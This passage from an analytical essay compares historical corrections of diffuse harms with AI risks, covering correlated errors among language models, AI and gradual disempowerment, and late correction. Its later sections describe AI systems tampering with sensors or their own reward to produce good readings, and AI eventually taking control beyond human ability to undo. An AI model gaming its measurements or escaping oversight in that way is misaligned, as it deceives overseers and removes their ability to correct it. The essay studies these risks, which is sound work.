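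China was among the quickest cases to be corrected and tobacco among the slowest, although observers were least independent in China and among the most independent in the case of tobacco. The independence of observers therefore can't be all that decides how fast societies correct a harm. A likely reason for the difference is that in the quicker cases somebody powerful stood to gain from the correction once the harm had been measured. DuPont had substitutes to sell, carmakers needed unleaded petrol for their catalytic converters, and leaders in Beijing wanted figures that city officials had not falsified. No industry of that size stood to gain when smokers quit, and nicotine made quitting hard. Six cases are too few to separate these causes, but they suggest that independent observers matter most for establishing a harm, and that correcting it then depends a good deal on who benefits.

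### What helped societies notice

The four older corrections had only two aids in common, a physical trace and an outsider with other funding. The physical trace is the more informative finding, because anyone looking back at a success can usually find an outsider. Lead in ice, atmospheric ozone, particles in Beijing's air and death certificates all allowed doubters to repeat the measurements, and in each case most of the argument about whether the harm was real eventually stopped. Social media has left no trace of this kind, and researchers who agree on the size of its average effect still disagree about whether it amounts to harm.

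A trace is hard to interpret without a clean baseline. The British already had one at Halley, Patterson recovered one from ice, and Hammond and Horn used men who had never smoked as a substitute. Other researchers took advantage of gradual rollouts, comparing colleges that already had Facebook, or cities that already had public air readings, with those that did not yet have them. This last method suits AI best, but it is hard to use when a model reaches most of the world in the same week, because few places without the model remain for comparison.

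Forced disclosure did less to correct the older harms than many people assume. The tobacco companies' files came out after most of the public had accepted that smoking was harmful, and no similar release was needed for ozone, lead or smog. Disclosure matters far more when a product's maker holds the only good data, as Meta and OpenAI do. Rival outlets also helped by spreading what others had found. Fewer people would have heard about the harms of smoking and smog without *Reader's Digest* and the Chinese phone apps that copied the US embassy's air-quality figures.

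### When one model serves every observer

Lead contaminated laboratories and cigarette money influenced magazines, but neither product could interfere with both research and reporting, as AI can. Suppose a companion chatbot makes teenagers lonelier. AI agents may submit some of the responses to the survey meant to detect this. A psychologist may use a model to analyse the answers and write the paper, a reporter may use one to summarise it, and an official may use one to prepare a briefing. A parent may then ask an assistant whether the chatbot is safe. If they all rely on the same model, a mistake at one step can carry through to every later step.

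Weakly supported AI output can also become a polished document that no longer shows how weak its support was. Kasneci and Kasneci call this "uncertainty laundering". They describe a "calibration debt", a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance independent checks would justify. Months of good answers increase people's trust, and serious failures may be too rare to lower it again.

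A calculation shows how much shared mistakes can matter. Suppose five observers watch for diffuse harms and each misses 30 per cent of them. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five miss the same harm is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24 per cent, which is roughly one harm in 400.

Now suppose that all five use a faulty tool that hides 20 per cent of harms from them, and that each independently misses 12.5 per cent of the rest. Each observer still misses 30 per cent of harms, because 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3. But the share missed by all five rises to 20 per cent, about 80 times what it was before. Testing the observers one at a time would not reveal this change.

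Hiring five more observers with the same tool would hardly help, because its fault would make them miss the same harms. A sixth observer who does not use the tool would help more than any number of skilled observers who do, even if he missed half of all harms. He would cut the share that everyone misses from 20 to 10 per cent.

Shared errors are not always worse than independent ones. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) consider two judgements that are each right 80 per cent of the time. If a task fails only when both are wrong, it fails 4 per cent of the time with independent errors and 20 per cent with fully shared ones. If it fails when either is wrong, sharing errors reduces failures from 36 to 20 per cent. Noticing a harm resembles the first task, because one alert observer can start a correction. But independence also increases false alarms. If five independent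 observers each wrongly accuse one harmless product in ten, together they accuse 41 per cent of harmless products. This is a real drawback, but other observers can check an accusation, and they cannot check a harm that no one has reported.

### How often AI models make the same mistakes

The 20 per cent in the example was made up. Researchers have measured how far real models share errors, mostly with questions that have known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors, as did accurate models from different companies.

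Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences, each already judged by a hundred people, and asked how the second sentence related to the first. All nine models disagreed with the human majority on 51 pairs. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair on average. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By a standard formula, *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r* are worth *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent votes, which here gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. As *k* grows, the result approaches 1/*r*, so even a thousand models with the same average correlation would be worth fewer than three independent ones.

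People share errors too. Treating people as interchangeable, Kohli estimated that panels of ten were equivalent to four to six independent votes, about twice the figure for the models.

More capable models still tend to be wrong together. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three competing companies, on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. Beaumaster and Schrater found something similar when three copies of one model had to infer hidden facts about a teammate in a game. A single copy of GPT-5.4-mini was wrong 32 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for the much stronger Claude Opus 5.5. The chance that all three copies were wrong fell only from 16 to 9 per cent. If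 their errors had been independent, it would have fallen from 3.4 to 0.15 per cent.

*ClinEdge* (2026) describes seven AI systems that all missed the same second fracture on one hip X-ray. Such examples can exaggerate how much the systems' errors overlap. Overall, their verdicts matched 74 per cent of the time, compared with the 67 per cent expected if they failed independently.

A test of AI models on Colombian law is useful for understanding the history of diffuse harms because it shows how a majority can override a correct answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4 per cent, so on about 14 per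 cent of the questions the vote missed a correct answer that some model had given. Research on lead was in much the same position in 1965, when Patterson was right but in the minority, and his answer prevailed because of a better measurement.

Encouragingly, *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) presents agreement among different models as a useful check on reasoning. Its whole panel of four did agree on an answer marked wrong for six problems. Four of these were real errors, and each came from a shared habit, such as reporting an energy per mole when the expected answer was per gram. Outsiders can also look for models that differ. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) measured the similarity of 38 models' writing by how well a program could compress their texts together. On ten unrelated tests, the least similar pairs shared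 about half as many excess errors as the most similar pairs, though they still shared more errors than chance would predict.

Weaker models can serve the same purpose as the mediocre outsider. When Hossain and colleagues added five small, downloadable models to six leading ones, the number of independent votes doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. But the majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5 per cent of the time, slightly less often than that of the three strongest alone. A newsroom that wants the best single answer should therefore ask the best models, but it should ask others as well if it is looking for what those models miss.

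All these figures call for some caution. If an answer key contains mistakes, models that give the same correct answer will be counted as making the same error, and this problem grows as models improve. Nobody has established why the errors coincide. Hossain and colleagues found that one common training method did not make small models' errors more alike. Exam questions also have answers that somebody already knows, whereas the argument about AI depends on whether different models overlook the same social harms, which no study has tested.

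### A harm with no unit

A gradual loss of human influence over the economy or the state might leave no record comparable to the transcript of a chatbot giving a teenager dangerous advice. Kulveit and colleagues write that for many of the systems they would like to measure, "we lack external reference points". A clean laboratory can compare the lead in ice from 1700 and 1970, but no one has a unit for how much say people have over their economy, or a measurement from 1970 to compare with today's.

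Kulveit and colleagues suggest substitutes. Statisticians could track AI's share of national income, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI, and the proportion of popular films, songs and articles created by people. They could also track the complexity of new laws, as a sign of whether people can still understand them. A few such indicators would have good baselines. Workers' share of American national income, for example, has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century, so a large fall would be easy to notice.

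People would still argue about what the fall meant, since income can shift from workers to shareholders without anyone losing control to machines. Other indicators would depend on company records, which would list a manager as the human decision-maker even if they approved everything a model recommended.

Ordinary measures of well-being might even improve. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which people grow richer while losing influence, and Christiano expected much the same in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. He thought educated people would reasonably disagree about whether things were going well. Lead exposure, by contrast, raised the level of lead in a child's blood whether or not her parents felt prosperous.

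### Readings that look good

Where a measurement does exist, it may be easier to change the reading than the thing it measures. Beijing judged officials in Xi'an partly on air-quality readings, and they stuffed cotton into the air samplers. Training an AI system to produce good readings creates the same pressure.

Christiano discussed this problem with Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, in the comments beneath the essay. Christiano had suggested that developers could stop AI systems from killing people by training them to take actions whose predicted results would look acceptable to people watching on video. Shulman replied by quoting Christiano's own earlier work, according to which such a system can succeed either by making the world good or by controlling what reaches the camera, which is usually much easier. Suppose a city asks an AI system to lower the pollution readings at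 one monitoring station. Closing a steelworks would lower them, but so would spraying water near the sensor, at a tiny fraction of the cost. A system that learns by trial and error could settle on the water without intending to deceive anyone.

Christiano answered that people would probably avoid the most blatant failures for a long time. He argued that most ways of corrupting a sensor pass through stages that leave hints, and that a weaker AI could recognise these hints so that training would discourage the corruption. He expected this defence to fail eventually.

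The case of the Chinese monitors gives some support to both men. Tampering left hints, which researchers found using satellite data and contract records. But the officials in Xi'an also learned to hide it by taking the cotton out at times. Training that penalises the tampering a checker notices can likewise leave the tampering it misses. Models already tamper on a small scale. Kasneci and Kasneci cite a 2024 study by Denison and colleagues in which models in deliberately exploitable settings went as far as interfering with their own reward.

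Accurate sensors would not be enough if they measured the wrong thing. Christiano thought the videos might still look fine after events had gone badly wrong, because seeing the problem would require understanding facts too complicated for people to follow. OpenAI's thumbs-up ratings in April 2025 had a simpler form of this problem, because they were genuine but measured only what users liked.

### When correction comes too late

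The corrections for lead and tobacco came late but still worked. Cigarettes killed millions of people without weakening the laboratories, courts and governments that eventually acted against them. Christiano told the podcast AXRP (2021) that AI could be different. Once people have built a collective system much more powerful than themselves, he said, they will eventually be unable to undo the change, because almost everyone who does anything in the world, by then mostly AI systems, will oppose undoing it.

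Kulveit and colleagues call such a loss of influence "effectively irreversible" and explain how an attempt to correct it could make it worse. If AI replaces most workers and the government supports them by taxing AI companies, people's incomes recover, but the government no longer needs their taxes and so has less reason to listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues point to states funded by oil revenue, where citizens tend to have less influence for this reason. Removing lead from petrol did not reduce people's power to demand further changes.

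Societies may also have little time to correct the harms of AI. Christiano guessed in 2019 that, if things did go wrong, AI might take control about a year after society went off course. The fastest completed correction among the cases, China's, took five years.

People can still undo most of what they have done with AI. OpenAI rolled back its flattering update within days. But protests later delayed GPT-4o's retirement, a mild case of people opposing a correction because they had come to depend on what needed correcting.

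### Rivals, direct experience and better AI

One reply is that AI has no single owner. OpenAI would gain from exposing a fault in Claude, and the United States and China would each gain from exposing faults in the other's AI. The embassy monitor in Beijing shows how useful a foreign rival can be, and Google's chatbot freed Allan Brooks from the delusion ChatGPT had encouraged.

This assumes that only one rival is responsible for the harm. When evidence threatened every cigarette maker, they planned a joint defence, whereas another industry, the carmakers, helped to get lead out of petrol. Competition between industries may therefore do more than competition among developers to expose harms that all developers' AI systems share. News publishers, for example, have a motive to investigate because they are losing readers to AI summaries, although some also sell their articles to developers.

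Rivals may also have their own reasons to look for each other's faults but lack independent tools for finding them. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of leading models from different companies were about as closely correlated (0.42) as those of three Google models (0.40). A developer that used its own model to search for faults in a competitor's could therefore miss the ones both models share. Rivalry between countries has a further limit, which Christiano described in his essay. A state that slows AI down to avoid its harms may fall behind economically and militarily, so a government may be keen to publicise another country's problem but reluctant to fix the same one at home.

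Another reply is that people do not need AI to tell them how their own lives are going. Beijing's residents could see the smog, and ChatGPT's users noticed the flattery within days. But this reply assumes that people can feel the harm and guess its cause. People exposed to lead could do neither, and Cheng's participants preferred the chatbot that made them less willing to end a quarrel. Christiano expected many ordinary people to sense that something had gone wrong, and even to demand reform, but he thought their demands would be poorly aimed. The argument over social media may already be an example. Parents correctly saw that their daughters were unhappier, but they could not tell from that alone how much Instagram was to blame.

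Shulman gave the most optimistic reply, though it was only partly optimistic. He doubted that AI would go on for long mostly doing what people want while slowly misleading them. If people had fairly well-aligned AI, which largely tries to do what they intend, he expected them to use it at once to build better-aligned AI and to undo most existing manipulation, such as Facebook's pursuit of clicks. If they had already lost the power to undo the manipulation, he expected them to go on to lose nearly all control. He therefore thought either of these outcomes more likely than anything in between.

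AI can do some of what Shulman has in mind, such as weakening people's belief in conspiracy theories. But his reply depends on people being able to tell fairly aligned AI from AI that merely seems so, which brings back the problem of the sensors. It also depends on whoever controls the AI wanting the manipulation to stop. Social media companies have employed many of the world's best AI researchers for years, and their feeds still compete for attention because attention makes money. With better AI, nobody could claim that the harm was impossible to find, but someone would still have to want to look for it.

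### The harms missing from the record

The history of diffuse harms contains only harms that somebody noticed. Suppose 100 such harms occurred in the twentieth century, and societies noticed 40 of them and corrected 32. A historian would find a success rate of 32 in 40, or 80 per cent. The true rate would be 32 per cent, but the historian could not count the 60 harms that nobody noticed.

Even a harm as large as lead's could easily have stayed among those 60. Patterson found the contamination only because he wanted to date rocks. If he had chosen another subject, somebody else might have found it ten or thirty years later.

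The harms missing from the record probably differ from those in it. People tend to notice a harm that starts suddenly, leaves a physical trace and can be compared with a clean baseline. The harms they never noticed are more likely to be gradual, to leave no trace and to have no baseline, which are also the features that worry people about AI. The record therefore makes correction look more effective than it is in general, and probably most of all for harms like the ones AI might cause.

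The record also leaves out some successes. Historians have little to write about when a company tests a product, finds a problem and quietly drops it, or when a society prevents a harm before it occurs. These omissions make the record look worse than it should, but prevented harms are weak evidence of whether societies can correct a harm that has already spread.

Ecologists face a similar problem when they count fish in a lake, and they have a way to estimate how many they never catch. The same method could estimate the number of undiscovered harms by comparing two observers' lists. Suppose that 30 harms exist, that one observer finds 20 and another 15, and that 10 appear on both lists. Multiplying 20 by 15 and dividing by 10 gives the correct total of 30. The two lists together contain 25 different harms, so five are still missing. The method works only if the observers are independent.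 If they share blind spots, their lists will tend to overlap more, perhaps by 14 harms. The same calculation then gives about 21, which is also the number of different harms they found, so the estimate would leave out the nine harms that neither observer found.
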